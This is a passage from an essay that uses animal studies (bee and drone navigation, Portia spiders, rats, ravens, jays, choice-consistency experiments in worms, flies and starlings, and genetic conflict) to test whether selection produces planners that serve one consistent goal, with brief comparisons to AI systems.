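A defender of the planning claim could accept all of this and reply that heuristics fail on hard, novel tasks. Soares's argument concerns projects so long and varied that no stored response stays reliable, and the calculation favours planning when cues are poor and the potential gain is large. *When to Plan* (2026) supports this reply. It describes an artificial agent that chooses between a planner and a faster reactive policy trained to copy the planner on familiar tasks. If planning takes almost no computation, the agent should always plan. If planning takes a great deal, the reactive policy is better except in the situations least like its training.

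Novelty can make cues less reliable, as the reply says, but it can also make a planner's predictions wrong. Tooby and Cosmides argue that even planning mechanisms rely on categories shaped by ancestral environments. If a new environment reduced the cue's reliability to 60% and the planner's to 70%, the planner would earn 7 − 1.5 = 5.5, less than the cue-follower's 6. *When to Plan* gave its planner an accurate model of the world, and Mugan and MacIver gave their prey one too. Planning is most useful when familiar parts appear in a new combination, as when someone locks a door in a building that a robot has already mapped.

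How often such situations arise also matters. Suppose that the brain tissue needed for planning uses up 0.1 units per decision, whether or not the animal plans. If the animal plans only when the cue falls to 60%, it gains 2.3 units each time. The tissue then gives a net benefit only if these occasions make up more than about 4% of all decisions. An animal with a stable way of life may encounter them less often than that. Developers can fill a system's training with unfamiliar problems and pay for far more computation than an animal could fuel with food. The cost–benefit theory therefore predicts more planning in systems trained on long, varied tasks than in most animals.

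It does not predict that one planner will control everything such a system does. Mugan and MacIver's third prey planned only in the parts of the grid where planning helped. Like the ground squirrel, an animal could plan well for food and for safety without weighing the two consistently.

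## Which animals plan, and how far ahead

The cost–benefit theory predicts planning where simple cues are unreliable and a good choice matters a lot. This is hard to test in animals because behaviour that looks like foresight often has a simpler explanation. Insect navigation shows how much an animal can achieve without foresight.

### Finding the way home

Honeybees forage up to several kilometres from the hive and return in an almost straight line, even after a winding trip out. They navigate mainly by path integration and remembered views. In path integration, the bee keeps a running total of the directions and distances it has travelled, and uses it to work out the way home. Errors accumulate in this total, so the bee relies increasingly on remembered views as it nears the hive. If both methods fail, it searches systematically.

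In *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights*, Ou, Hagenaars and colleagues (2026) gave a small drone the same two mechanisms. The drone first made a short flight around its home, as young bees do. A small neural network learned to estimate the direction and distance of home from a panoramic image, using path-integration estimates as training targets. On later trips the drone flew back by path integration, then used the network to correct the accumulated error. It came within half a metre of home on all flights of 30 to 110 metres, and on 70% of flights of 200 to 600 metres in windy conditions. The networks took up 3.4 and 42 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph.

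The drone keeps heading for home despite disturbances, so it meets the end-state definition of goal-directedness. But it never compares courses of action. At each moment it flies in the direction its running total or network gives.

### Do bees have maps?

A bee with a map of its surroundings could also fly directly between two places without having travelled that route before. *The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight* describes an experiment that seems to show this. Researchers trained bees to visit a feeder several hundred metres from the hive. They caught each bee as it was about to leave the feeder, carried it in a dark box to another part of the area it had explored, and tracked it by radar. The bee first flew the direction and distance that would have taken it home from the feeder. It then searched for a while, and finally flew straight for several hundred metres, either to the hive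 or to the feeder and then the hive, though it could see neither when it set off. Menzel (2023) proposes in *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees* that bees link remembered views into a network of places.

In *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, Cruse and Wehner (2011) argue that insects can navigate without an overall map. Their model uses path integration and a bank of separate landmark memories. *Navigating space and the developing mind* likewise argues that taking a new shortcut does not prove that an animal has a map.

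An animal can find a shortcut by simple arithmetic. Suppose a bee remembers that a feeder is 300 metres east of the hive and a flower patch is 400 metres north of it. Subtracting the first memory from the second gives the direct route from the feeder to the patch, which is 300 metres west and 400 metres north, or 500 metres in a straight line. Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, found that walking bumblebees store several such memories and can recall them at a familiar place to find their way home.

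Whether bees plan does not depend much on whether they have a map, because an animal can have a map, or any other world model, without planning. A bee that works out one straight line has not compared alternatives. The displaced bees may have weighed the hive against the feeder before they set off, but the radar tracks record only where they went.

### A spider that chooses a detour

*Portia* is a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders, often by taking an indirect route to a good place to attack. *Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that required such a detour. A spider stood on top of a tower with a view of two boxes, one holding lures made from dead prey and the other holding pieces of leaf. A separate walkway led to each box. Shallow water surrounded the apparatus, and *Portia* avoids getting wet, so the spider had to climb down,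 walk directly away from the lures and find the start of the walkway that led to them. After it left the top of the tower, the experimenters removed the lures. Of 266 spiders, 251 chose the correct walkway.

Each spider took the test once and had never seen the apparatus, so it could not have learned the answer by trial and error. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* reports a similar experiment in which all 15 species of spider-eating jumping spider chose the correct route more often than chance would predict.

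An inherited rule could explain these results. The spider might trace the walkway by eye from the prey back to its start, and then go there. Even then, it would be doing part of what a planner does, because it would choose its first steps according to where the whole route leads.

The spiders also remember something about their target. In another experiment that Cross and colleagues describe, a shutter hid the prey for 90 seconds. Spiders attacked less often if a different species of prey then appeared, but turning the same prey to face another way made no difference. In a third experiment, spiders were less likely to complete a detour if the number of prey had changed from one to two, or from two to one, while the prey was out of sight. A spider that simply valued prey should have welcomed the extra one, unless it saw a second spider as a danger. The experiments therefore show that *Portia*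 notices when an expectation fails, but they are weaker evidence of how it values the outcome.

Planning a route may not require a large brain. Nobody has counted the neurons in a jumping spider, but estimates for much larger spiders are only in the tens of thousands, compared with about 85 billion in a human.

*Portia* solves some problems by trial and error rather than foresight. When it invades another spider's web, it plucks the silk in many different ways and repeats whatever signal draws the right response. Experimenters put *Portia* on a small island in a tray of water, which it could leave by leaping or swimming. They made waves that helped spiders using one method and pushed back those using the other. The spiders usually repeated a method that had worked and switched after one that had failed.

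### Rats at a fork in the maze

In the 1930s the psychologist Edward Tolman noticed that rats often paused at a fork in a maze and looked one way and then the other before choosing. He suggested that they were trying out the options mentally. *A short natural history of mental time travels* (Osvath and Johansson, 2024) treats this behaviour, called vicarious trial and error, as early evidence of planning in warm-blooded animals.

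Later researchers could examine the brain during the pause. The hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, contains place cells, each of which is normally active when the rat is in one part of the maze. *The hippocampus and exploration* describes an experiment in which Johnson and Redish found that, when a rat was at a difficult choice point, place cells for other parts of the maze also fired. They fired in a coordinated way, representing successive positions along the paths ahead. *Neuronal signature of spatial decision-making during navigation by freely moving rats* reports something similar in rats about to leave a start box for one of three wells. About 64% of the cells active in the box represented the outward path.

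This activity might accompany a decision without contributing to it. Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012), in *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, found that damage to the hippocampus made rats choose less accurately in a task where the reward's location kept changing. Intact rats paused more before finding the new location than afterwards, which is consistent with pausing being helpful when the answer is uncertain. But the hippocampus also stores memories of places, so the damage could have reduced accuracy without affecting any simulation of the future.

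Place cells also provide little evidence about what the rat wants. In *Place cells on a maze encode routes rather than destinations*, rats ran along four routes, two of which ended at the same goal. The cells' activity differed between these two routes, so it reflected the path the rat was about to take rather than its destination. The evidence that rats also consider the value of an outcome comes from the devaluation experiments.

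The recordings and the devaluation results make rats the best-supported case of planning outside humans. The planning is brief, since the recordings concern the arms of a maze and the last few seconds before a run. *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* (Pezzulo, Cartoni and colleagues, 2016) notes that the forward sweeps appear early in learning and soon disappear as the choice becomes a habit. In its simulations of rats in a maze, the same shift occurs as the animal becomes more certain where the reward is.

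### Tools and tokens kept for later

Experiments on apes and ravens seem to show planning over much longer periods. In 2006 Mulcahy and Call taught orangutans and bonobos to get a reward from an apparatus with a tube or a hook. They then blocked access to the apparatus and let each ape choose between the useful tool and three useless objects. The ape waited in another room for an hour, or 14 hours in one experiment, and then returned. If it had taken the useful tool and brought it back, it could get the reward. The apes chose correctly more often than the 25% expected from guessing.

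Kabadayi and Osvath gave ravens a comparable test in 2017. The ravens learned to get food by dropping a stone into an apparatus and by trading a bottle cap to a person. Later they chose between the useful object and three distractors, and could use their choice only after 15 minutes or 17 hours. In some trials they could also choose a small piece of food to eat immediately. They usually took the stone or the cap instead, and by the 17-hour test they were choosing almost perfectly.

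Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, showed that a learning model with no ability to imagine the future can behave in much the same way. The model stores a value v for each action in each situation, and a value w for each situation itself. When an action leads from one situation to the next, both values change:

change in v = α(u′ + w′ − v)

change in w = α(u′ + w′ − w)

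Here u′ is the inborn value of whatever comes next, such as food, w′ is its learned value, and α sets the speed of learning. Value therefore spreads backwards from the food to the apparatus and then to the stone, as it spread from the coin to the door in the Atari example.

In Lind's simulations the good food is worth 6, the small reward is worth 2, and α is 0.2. Leaving aside the small cost of each action, the apparatus gains a value of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 the first time it leads to food. Picking up the stone starts to gain value on the second trial, because it leads to the apparatus. Picking up the stone is worth about 3 after 8 training trials, the minimum used for the stone, and picking up the bottle cap is worth almost 6 after the 35 trials used for the cap. Both actions are therefore worth more than the small reward before the test begins.

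The model also explains why the ravens did better than the apes. The ravens had more training, and they had already learned from handling the distractors that these produced nothing. Both species also kept earning rewards for correct choices during the tests. A simpler model, in which only immediate reward strengthens an action, could not reproduce the results, because picking up a stone brings no immediate reward.

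Lind's model casts doubt on whether the long delays show long-range planning. A raven that learned on Monday that bottle caps are valuable still knows it on Tuesday. A 17-hour delay tests how long the raven remembers their value, and it need not have thought about the next day when choosing.

Osvath and Kabadayi defended the raven study by defining flexible planning as deciding about a future that the animal cannot currently perceive, in a domain for which evolution has not specially prepared it. Lind points out that the model meets this definition too. A devaluation test, in which the raven no longer wants the food, would be more informative. A raven that predicted the exchange should then leave the cap alone, whereas in Lind's model the cap would keep its stored value.

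Mulcahy and Call tried to exclude simple learning in another way. In their last experiment, new apes received the reward for coming back with the right tool, without having to use it. If carrying the tool were just a rewarded response, they should have learned to keep bringing it back. They did so only 2 times out of 16. Lind's model fits this result worst of all, though Lind replies that the link between tool and reward was harder to learn when the apes did not use the tool.

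*Great apes can defer exchange* found that chimpanzees and orangutans could keep a token and trade it for food after a considerable delay, contradicting an earlier study in which apes failed. But the researchers acknowledged that the apes might have chosen the token only because training had so often paired it with reward.

Lind shows that associative learning could explain these studies, but not that it does. The simulations underestimated how well the ravens did with the stone, and Lind had to guess how much the animals knew at the start. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* adds that newly hatched chicks with no earlier experience of the problem can walk away from something they want to get around a barrier, which learning from past rewards cannot explain. Still, such learning can explain most of what the tool and token studies found, so those studies add little evidence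 that animals plan hours ahead.

### Food for the next morning

Another objection is that the apes and ravens in these studies may have wanted the food the whole time. According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, only humans can act for a need they do not currently feel. A hungry ape that saves a tool for a later meal does not contradict this hypothesis.

Raby and colleagues tested the hypothesis in 2007 with western scrub-jays, birds that cache, or hide, food and recover it later. Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021) describe the design in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future*. On six successive days, each jay spent the first two hours in one of two compartments, one that always had food at that time and one that never did. It could eat freely for the rest of the day. On the sixth evening, it could cache food in both compartments for the first time. The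 jays cached more in the compartment where they had gone hungry in the mornings. In a second experiment, each compartment offered a different food for breakfast, and the jays tended to cache in each compartment the food it had lacked.

The birds had not been able to cache food earlier in the experiment, so they could not have learned that caching in one place worked better. But they might have an inherited tendency to spread food evenly by hiding it where they have not found that kind of food before. Such a tendency would make it harder for thieves to take everything, and would not require the birds to think about the next day.

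Other experiments tested the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis more directly by letting jays eat their fill of one food before they cached. The birds still hid that food if it would be scarce when they came back. However, they had several rounds of caching and recovery, so in later rounds they could have repeated what had worked before.

Amodio and colleagues designed a test in which planning and spreading food evenly would produce opposite patterns. Eurasian jays visited three compartments in rotation for nine days, while the food alternated every other day. A bird that followed both cycles could work out what each compartment would offer next, whereas one that only evened out supplies would respond to how often each compartment had offered each food. Six birds took part in each of two experiments, and neither explanation fitted well. In the first, a model in which the compartment made no difference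 had a probability of 0.997. In the second, which varied whether there was food at all, that model had a probability of 0.72, compared with 0.16 for even spreading and 0.002 for planning.

This is only weak evidence against planning. In the first experiment, one bird cached nothing and another cached a single item. The schedule was also more complicated than the one in the scrub-jay study, and wild jays are unlikely to encounter food that comes and goes on a cycle of a few days.

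Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023), in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, compared the explanations across 28 published experiments. Clayton also worked on the original scrub-jay study. In one of their models, a bird replays remembered events before deciding where to cache. In the other, the bird gets hungry, remembers what it hid, where and when, and changes its tendency to cache with experience, but it never imagines the future. Whenever this bird is hungry near a possible hiding place, its tendency to cache there slowly increases. It would therefore hide more food in the compartment where it had spent hungry mornings.

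The model without planning reproduced the results at least as well as the model with planning. The simulations also suggest that many of the experiments used too few birds. With the original numbers of birds, only about half of the simulated experiments reproduced the most important statistical results, but with ten times as many birds, 85% to 90% did. Brea and colleagues think small samples could explain why researchers who repeated the breakfast experiment with six Canada jays did not get the same result.

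The scrub-jay study remains the most direct challenge to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis but does not refute it. The simulated bird stores food for the next day because it was hungry on previous mornings. If real jays work the same way, they can meet a future need by caching food without representing that need.

### How often selection has produced planners

Rats show that planning can evolve in mammals, and *Portia* suggests that a limited form can evolve in spiders. The evidence for birds is more disputed, though Osvath and Johansson think that some birds come close to the great apes. On their account, birds and mammals developed these abilities separately after their last common ancestor, which lived about 325 million years ago. Both groups became warm-blooded and now use about 20 times as much energy as reptiles. Because they needed so much food, it became worthwhile to remember where resources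 were and to compare options before setting out. Both groups also have at least 20 times as many neurons as reptiles of the same size.

The three groups that plan did not evolve the ability fully independently, so they are weaker evidence that selection repeatedly favours planning than three separate origins would be. Bennett (2021), in *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?*, compares this with wings. Birds and bats evolved flight separately, but the wings of both evolved from front legs inherited from a common ancestor. Birds and mammals similarly inherited a hippocampus, and even some fish can take new routes to a goal. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* traces those two abilities back to an ancestor that vertebrates share with spiders.

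The three cases are still evidence despite the animals' shared ancestry, because selection had to favour planning in each, just as it had to favour flight in both birds and bats. But planning may have been unusually easy to evolve from the traits these animals already shared, so the cases show less about what selection would produce from a different starting point.

Most lineages show little sign of planning. Bacteria and plants have no neurons, and most animal species are arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders. Researchers have described 17 species of *Portia*, out of more than 6,000 species of jumping spider. Most jumping spiders probably hunt insects. Amphibians have survived since long before the first mammals, and their brains, according to Osvath and Johansson, still resemble those of their fish ancestors in several ways. All these lineages have been under selection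 for as long as ours.

This count is rough, because researchers have compared few species and usually test the ones they expect to be clever. Few people would have expected a spider such as *Portia* to choose a detour in advance. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* argues that biologists should choose their starting explanation based on what they know about how an animal lives. *Portia* has excellent eyesight and hunts prey that behave in many different ways, so biologists can reasonably expect it to have complex cognition. By the same reasoning, they have less reason to expect planning in an animal that waits for food to drift past.

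The animal record therefore supports a conditional claim, that selection tends to favour planning in animals that move through varied surroundings, can perceive or remember what lies ahead, and gain enough from better choices to offset the energy used by the brain tissue. The simulations in which planning helped prey mainly in patchy habitats are consistent with this. The record does not support the broader claim that strong selection for survival and reproduction generally produces planners. It also provides little evidence about the long projects in Soares's argument, because humans are the only animals known to plan for months or years.

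## Whether an animal's choices serve one consistent goal

Whether an animal plans doesn't determine whether its choices are consistent, so researchers test the unity claim separately. They offer an animal many combinations of options and look for choices that no single ranking could produce. Honeybees, jays and worms have all made such choices. Some of these results may still be compatible with a single goal. The animal's hunger may have changed, for example, and a choice that looks inconsistent can be the one that brings it the most food.

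### Two tests of consistency

A ground squirrel that prefers seeds to a mate, a mate to its burrow, and its burrow to seeds violates transitivity, because its preferences form a cycle.

A second principle, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that adding a worse option should not change the ratio in which an animal chooses between the existing ones. If the animal gives each option a fixed value, the new option takes some choices from each of the others but leaves the ratio between them the same. *Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice* (Rivalan, Winter and Nachev, 2017) gives an example of a violation. An animal that can choose A or B takes A 60% of the time. When C is also available, it takes A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%. The ratio of A to B has risen from 3 to 2 to 7 to 2, though neither option has changed.

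Sharoni Shafir reported intransitive preferences in foraging honeybees in 1994, and took this as a sign that bees compare the options in front of them instead of valuing each one separately. Gray jays have also shown intransitive preferences. In one experiment they collected raisins from tubes, where raisins deeper inside probably seemed riskier to reach. All the jays preferred one raisin 28 centimetres inside a tube to two raisins further in, and preferred those two to three raisins further in still. None preferred the one raisin to the three.

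The most thorough search for cycles used *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues (2019), in *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, placed 100 to 200 worms in the middle of a dish, with a different attractive smell or taste on each side, and counted how many went each way. They tested seven substances at various concentrations, plus a neutral option, for a total of 28 options and 378 pairings. In more than 85% of the pairings, the worms preferred the option that had attracted them more strongly on its own.

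The 28 options form 3,276 possible sets of three, but the data were precise enough to classify only 351 of them. Of these, 243 combined three different substances, and about 3% of those were full cycles. The researchers warn that this rate depends heavily on which substances they chose. Repeated experiments confirmed one cycle, in which the worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole.

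A group's choices can form a cycle even if each member is consistent, as the three company directors' votes did. To check for this, Iwanir and colleagues retested the few worms that had chosen trimethylthiazole over diacetyl. Most of them now chose diacetyl, so they were not a minority with a stable preference for trimethylthiazole. The cycle seems to begin in the worms' sense of smell. A moderate background of diacetyl made trimethylthiazole repel them, but a background of trimethylthiazole did not change how strongly diacetyl attracted them. Sensory neurons also responded differently to the two combinations.

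### Consistent flies and consistent worms

Fruit flies choose mates much more consistently. Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017), in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, gave males a choice between females from two of ten inbred lines, and tested all 45 pairings. Of the sets of three lines, 95% were transitive, compared with about 75% expected by chance, since two of the eight possible outcomes for three pairings are cycles. A repeat of the experiment gave 95% again, and males from an unrelated strain gave 99%.

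Each male made only one choice, so these figures describe groups of flies rather than individuals. The ranking also reflects the females' behaviour, because males mostly mated with females from the lines that accepted them soonest. When the researchers removed the females' heads so that they could not respond, males still tended to stay closer to the more popular line in four of five comparisons. The popular lines also tended to produce more offspring, though only after the researchers excluded one productive but unpopular line.

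*C. elegans* has passed a test of consistency too. Economists change prices to test whether a shopper's purchases could maximize any utility function. Suppose a shopper has $8, and oranges cost $2 and apples $1. The shopper buys three oranges and two apples. The next week the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys two oranges and three apples. Each week, the other week's basket would have cost only $7, leaving $1 for more fruit. No stable preference that favors more fruit over less can explain both purchases.

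In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) adapted this test for worms. They held one worm at a time between two streams of liquid, one carrying nutritious bacteria and the other a less nutritious kind. The worm could move its head between the streams, and electrodes recorded each contraction of its throat as it fed. Diluting a food acted like a price increase, because each contraction then brought in fewer bacteria. The worms ate less of a food when it was more dilute, and fed mostly on the poorer bacteria when the better ones were dilute enough. Across seven combinations of concentrations, their average choices contained no contradiction.

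The seven combinations were an easy test, since random choices would pass it 87% of the time. Each worm also faced only one combination, for 12 minutes, so the averages come from different worms. Katzen and colleagues fitted a curve to the results and used it to predict choices in a harder test, which random choices would pass only 6% of the time. The predicted choices passed in at least 98% of simulations, but no worm has taken the harder test.

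### Why one species can give both results

Iwanir and colleagues compared many substances, so their experiment could detect a cycle of preferences among three of them. Katzen and colleagues compared different amounts of two foods, so their feeding test could not have detected a worm that ranked three foods in a cycle. With only two goods, a cycle of three or more choices can occur only if two of the choices directly contradict each other, as the shopper's did.

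The mechanisms also differ. Worms in feeding experiments can learn a food's quality by eating it, and in Katzen and colleagues' experiments this learning depended on dopamine, a chemical signal in the nervous system. The worms in the dish followed inborn responses to smells and tastes, and one smell could distort the response to another. An animal may therefore choose consistently when one mechanism guides it and inconsistently when another does.

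Consistency also seems to depend on how many ways the options differ. Rivalan and colleagues gave mice water from dispensers that differed either in how much they delivered or in how often they delivered it, and the mice chose consistently in both cases. The researchers note that, with one exception, animals had chosen inconsistently only when the options differed in more than one respect. The jays, for example, had to weigh the number of raisins against their depth. But the male flies ranked females consistently even though the females differed in smell, size and behaviour.

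The unity claim concerns all of an animal's goals together, but most findings of consistent choice come from tests within one domain, such as food against food or mate against mate. An animal could pass all of these tests and still not trade food against safety at a steady rate.

An animal can also pass these tests without planning. Katzen and colleagues propose that the worm simply bends its head further towards the side where the attractive chemicals are getting stronger. They point out that choosing as if to maximize utility does not show that an animal reasons about its choices.

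### Hunger can look like irrationality

Someone may prefer lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee straight after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) uses this example to show that a cycle of preferences is weak evidence of inconsistency if the chooser's state changes between choices. Experimenters can tell a human what the options are, but an animal has to learn this by trying them. If the options are foods, learning about different sets of options can leave some animals better fed than others.

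Schuck-Paim and colleagues tested this with starlings. The birds chose between a larger amount of food after a longer wait and a smaller amount after a shorter one. The researchers then added one of two decoys, each giving half as much food per second of waiting as the main options. Over a whole session, however, one decoy gave the birds more food than the other.

When the researchers did not correct for this difference in food, the birds tended to favour the larger, later reward more strongly with the poorer decoy, so comparing choices across the two conditions produced apparent violations of independence. A second group received extra food to make up the difference, and their preferences did not change. In a further experiment without decoys, extra food alone shifted the birds' preferences. Within each condition, the presence of the decoy during a choice made no significant difference.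 Each group had only six birds, but all the comparisons suggest that hunger explains the shift.

The same explanation may apply to another experiment with gray jays. One group first made 25 choices between one raisin and three, while a second group made 25 choices between two tubes with one raisin each. Both groups then chose between one raisin 30 centimetres inside a tube and three raisins 70 centimetres inside. The second group was more willing to go deeper into a tube for three raisins. The researchers inferred that the earlier options had distorted the birds' judgement. Schuck-Paim and colleagues note that the first group had already collected about 62 raisins per bird and the second 25, so the second group had more reason to take a risk.

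They reinterpret a hummingbird experiment in a similar way. Two types of artificial flower gave the birds 81.9 and 92.0 joules per second, and a decoy gave 59.5. The birds preferred the richest flower more strongly when the decoy was present. Birds that visited the two better flowers equally would gain about 87 joules per second. If 20% of their visits went to the decoy instead, the average would fall to about 81, which could leave them hungrier. Nobody has tested whether hunger explains the stronger preference.

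Hunger might also make consistency more valuable. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* describes a monkey, Ada, whose choices between foods formed several cycles when she was full. Choosing the wrong food matters less to a full monkey than to a hungry one, so this fits the idea that animals are most consistent where inconsistency harms them most.

Schuck-Paim and colleagues do not claim that hunger explains every violation. Hunger explains the worms' cycle poorly, because the worms were genetically identical and grew up under the same conditions, and changing only the background smell could reverse a preference.

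### Starlings that give up food for useless information

Some animals choose consistently and still do badly. In *Irrational choice and the value of information*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015) offered starlings two options. The first brought food 20% of the time, and a coloured light showed immediately whether food would arrive ten seconds later. The second brought food 50% of the time, but its lights gave no useful information. The starlings preferred the first option, even though they could not use the information because they had to wait ten seconds either way.

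The starlings came to choose the first option 99.9% of the time, and so gave up 60% of the food they could have had. When the researchers cut that option's chance of food to 10%, the birds still chose it almost every time, and they abandoned it only when it never brought food. They also understood what the lights meant, because when they could choose between the lights themselves, they preferred the one that meant food was coming to the uninformative ones, and the uninformative ones to the one that meant no food was coming.

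Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by how hunting works in the wild. A predator can abandon a chase once it sees that its prey will escape, so it wastes little time on hunts it knows will fail. Suppose a starling's learning ignores time spent waiting after it knows that no food will come. Ten choices of the informative option then bring 2 rewards for 20 seconds of counted waiting, or one every 10 seconds. Ten choices of the other option bring 5 rewards for 100 seconds, or one every 20, so the informative option seems twice as good.

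If the explanation is right, the preference should disappear when the informative light comes on only at the end of the wait. In a second experiment, starlings tested this way chose the 50% option almost every time.

This explanation also requires the birds to ignore the 25 seconds between trials. If they counted those seconds, the informative option would bring 2 rewards in 270 seconds and the other option 5 in 350, so the other option would still be better. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that ignoring this time is natural too, because animals learn the value of a signal relative to its surroundings, and both options share the time between trials.

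An observer who saw only the starlings' choices between the two options would find a stable ranking. That ranking does not maximize food in the laboratory, and the starlings follow it because of how they learn. Consistent choices are therefore weak evidence that an animal is pursuing the goal an observer would expect.

### A cycle that brings in the most food

Conversely, an animal can violate both transitivity and independence while gaining food at the highest possible rate, as McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014) showed in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*. According to the University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, the premises of their model are that the options available now indicate which options are likely to be available soon, and that at least one option takes a different amount of time to handle.

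A simpler case with invented numbers shows how such a cycle can arise. An animal finds two foods at a time. It can eat only one at a time, and the other disappears after a fixed period unless the animal has started eating it. When nothing is left, the animal forages elsewhere and gains 1 unit of energy a minute.

| Food | Energy | Minutes to eat | Minutes until it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 6 | 3 |
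| B | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 5 |

If the animal finds both A and B, it will lose the one it doesn't eat first. Eating A brings 14 units in six minutes. Eating B and then foraging elsewhere for two minutes brings 11 units in the same time, so the animal should choose A.

If the animal finds B and C, it should choose B, because C will still be there afterwards. Eating B and then C brings it 14 units in six minutes. If it starts with C, it loses B, and four minutes of foraging elsewhere bring its total to only 9 units.

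If it finds A and C, it can eat C in two minutes and still have time to start on A, for a total of 19 units in eight minutes. If it starts with A, it loses C and ends up with 16, so it should choose C.

The animal therefore chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, and gets the most energy each time. If there were nothing else to eat after each choice, it would still choose A over B and B over C, but it would choose A over C. A trader could not easily use the cycle as a money pump, because a straight swap of one food for another would not include the second meal that makes C better than A.

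The economist Herbert Gintis told Nature News, in *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014), that such results are not surprising. In his view, the choices only seem to violate transitivity, because there are really more than three options. In the example, "C with A to follow" and "C with nothing to follow" are different options, and the animal ranks them differently. According to *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, the 2014 model produces violations of independence only when options may later become unavailable.

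The time an option takes may explain some odd choices by animals. D'Onofrio, Gastaldi and Addessi (2025), in *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys*, let 12 capuchins choose between a favourite food alone and the same food with a less-liked item added. As a group, the monkeys preferred to have both. But when they liked the extra item much less and the next trial was ten seconds away, eight showed no clear preference. With 30 seconds between trials, five did. A monkey that spends time on less-liked food may delay its next chance at its favourite, and the delay matters more when that chance is close.

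An animal can therefore choose inconsistently among options while still consistently serving its fitness. Biologists can describe the same behaviour as a cycle of preferences among foods or as a single policy for gaining energy. But the second description needs evidence about how the animal lives, such as how long its foods usually last. Without it, a biologist could explain away any cycle by inventing a suitable environment, much as one can always invent a utility function over whole histories to fit any behaviour. Tanya Latty, a behavioural ecologist, suggested to Nature News that researchers could train animals to forage for items that disappear and reappear at different rates. Nobody has shown that the worms' cyclic preferences among smells raise their fitness, and the cycle may be a side effect of how their sensory neurons work.

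### Whether the organism is one agent

Anyone who speaks of an animal's policy for raising its fitness is treating the whole animal as one agent. Birch (2015), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, notes that this view is widespread in some areas of biology, although population geneticists tend to distrust the idea that natural selection maximizes fitness.

In the 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Samir Okasha separates two versions of the idea. In the first, the agent is the organism that selection has shaped. In the second, the agent is selection itself, which supposedly chooses among variants as a breeder would. Okasha is more critical of the second version, but defends the first for organisms that have what the book calls unity of purpose. This requires an organism's traits to have evolved because they serve one overall goal, its fitness.

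Experiments with yeast give one reason to doubt that selection is an agent with a goal. *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast* describes populations of virus-carrying yeast in which selection acted both among the viruses inside each cell and among the cells. These populations evolved to be less fit than their ancestors. An agent that aimed at higher fitness would have kept the ancestors. Selection only favours whatever does better against its current competitors, so a series of local improvements can end in an overall loss of fitness.

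The case for a single purpose is stronger for the organism, because its genes usually depend on the same body to reach the next generation. A gene that helps a mouse find food also helps the mouse's other genes. But some genes spread even though they harm the organism. Normally each of an animal's two copies of a gene goes to about half of its offspring. In house mice, a stretch of DNA called the *t* haplotype disables sperm that do not carry it, so a male with one copy passes it to most of his offspring. Males with two copies are usually sterile or die before birth.

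Suppose a male without the cheating version of a gene has 10 offspring, and 5 of them inherit a given ordinary version. The cheating version reduces his offspring to 8, but 90% of them inherit it, or 7.2 on average. It therefore leaves more copies than the ordinary version, even though its carrier has 20% fewer young. Because the cheating version evolved by spreading itself rather than by serving the animal's overall fitness, it violates unity of purpose.

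Genes that obey the usual rules of inheritance can also conflict. In many mammals, a female's litters may have different fathers, so genes that a fetus inherited from its father can gain by taking more from the mother, even if this leaves less for her later young. Genes from the mother gain less this way, because those later young are more likely to carry them. In fetal mice, the father's copy of a gene called *Igf2* promotes growth and the mother's copy is mostly silent. The reverse is true of a second gene, *Igf2r*, which helps remove the growth factor that *Igf2* produces. The biologist David Haig interprets this pattern as a conflict between the two parents' genes. On this view, the pup's size is a compromise, and no single goal explains both genes.

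These cases show that an animal's unity of purpose is a matter of degree. When a gene reduces the number of offspring its carrier has, selection favors genes elsewhere in the genome that suppress it, which can restore some of the lost unity. Most features of an eye or a wing can still be explained by what they do for the whole animal.

Even if an organism fully met Okasha's condition of unity of purpose, that would not show that its choices serve one consistent goal, because the condition concerns why its traits evolved rather than how it chooses. A cactus could meet the condition without having any preferences. An animal could meet it with separate drives for food, sex and safety, each of which evolved because it raised fitness, and still trade food for safety at a different rate every day. A mouse with a cheating gene would not fully meet the condition, but it might still choose consistently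 among foods and nest sites.

### Human wants and contraception

Being able to plan does not seem to be enough to give an animal a single goal. Humans plan years ahead, yet they pursue food, sex, friendship, status, comfort, knowledge and children, and often have to give up one to get another. They can also plan in ways that reduce the number of their descendants.

The standard example is contraception, which resembles the contingency tests on rats and people because it breaks most of the connection between sex and children. If people had sex only to have children, they would have no reason to have it while using contraception. People still do, and habit is a poor explanation because they know what contraception does and often go to some trouble to get it. They value other things about sex, such as pleasure and closeness.

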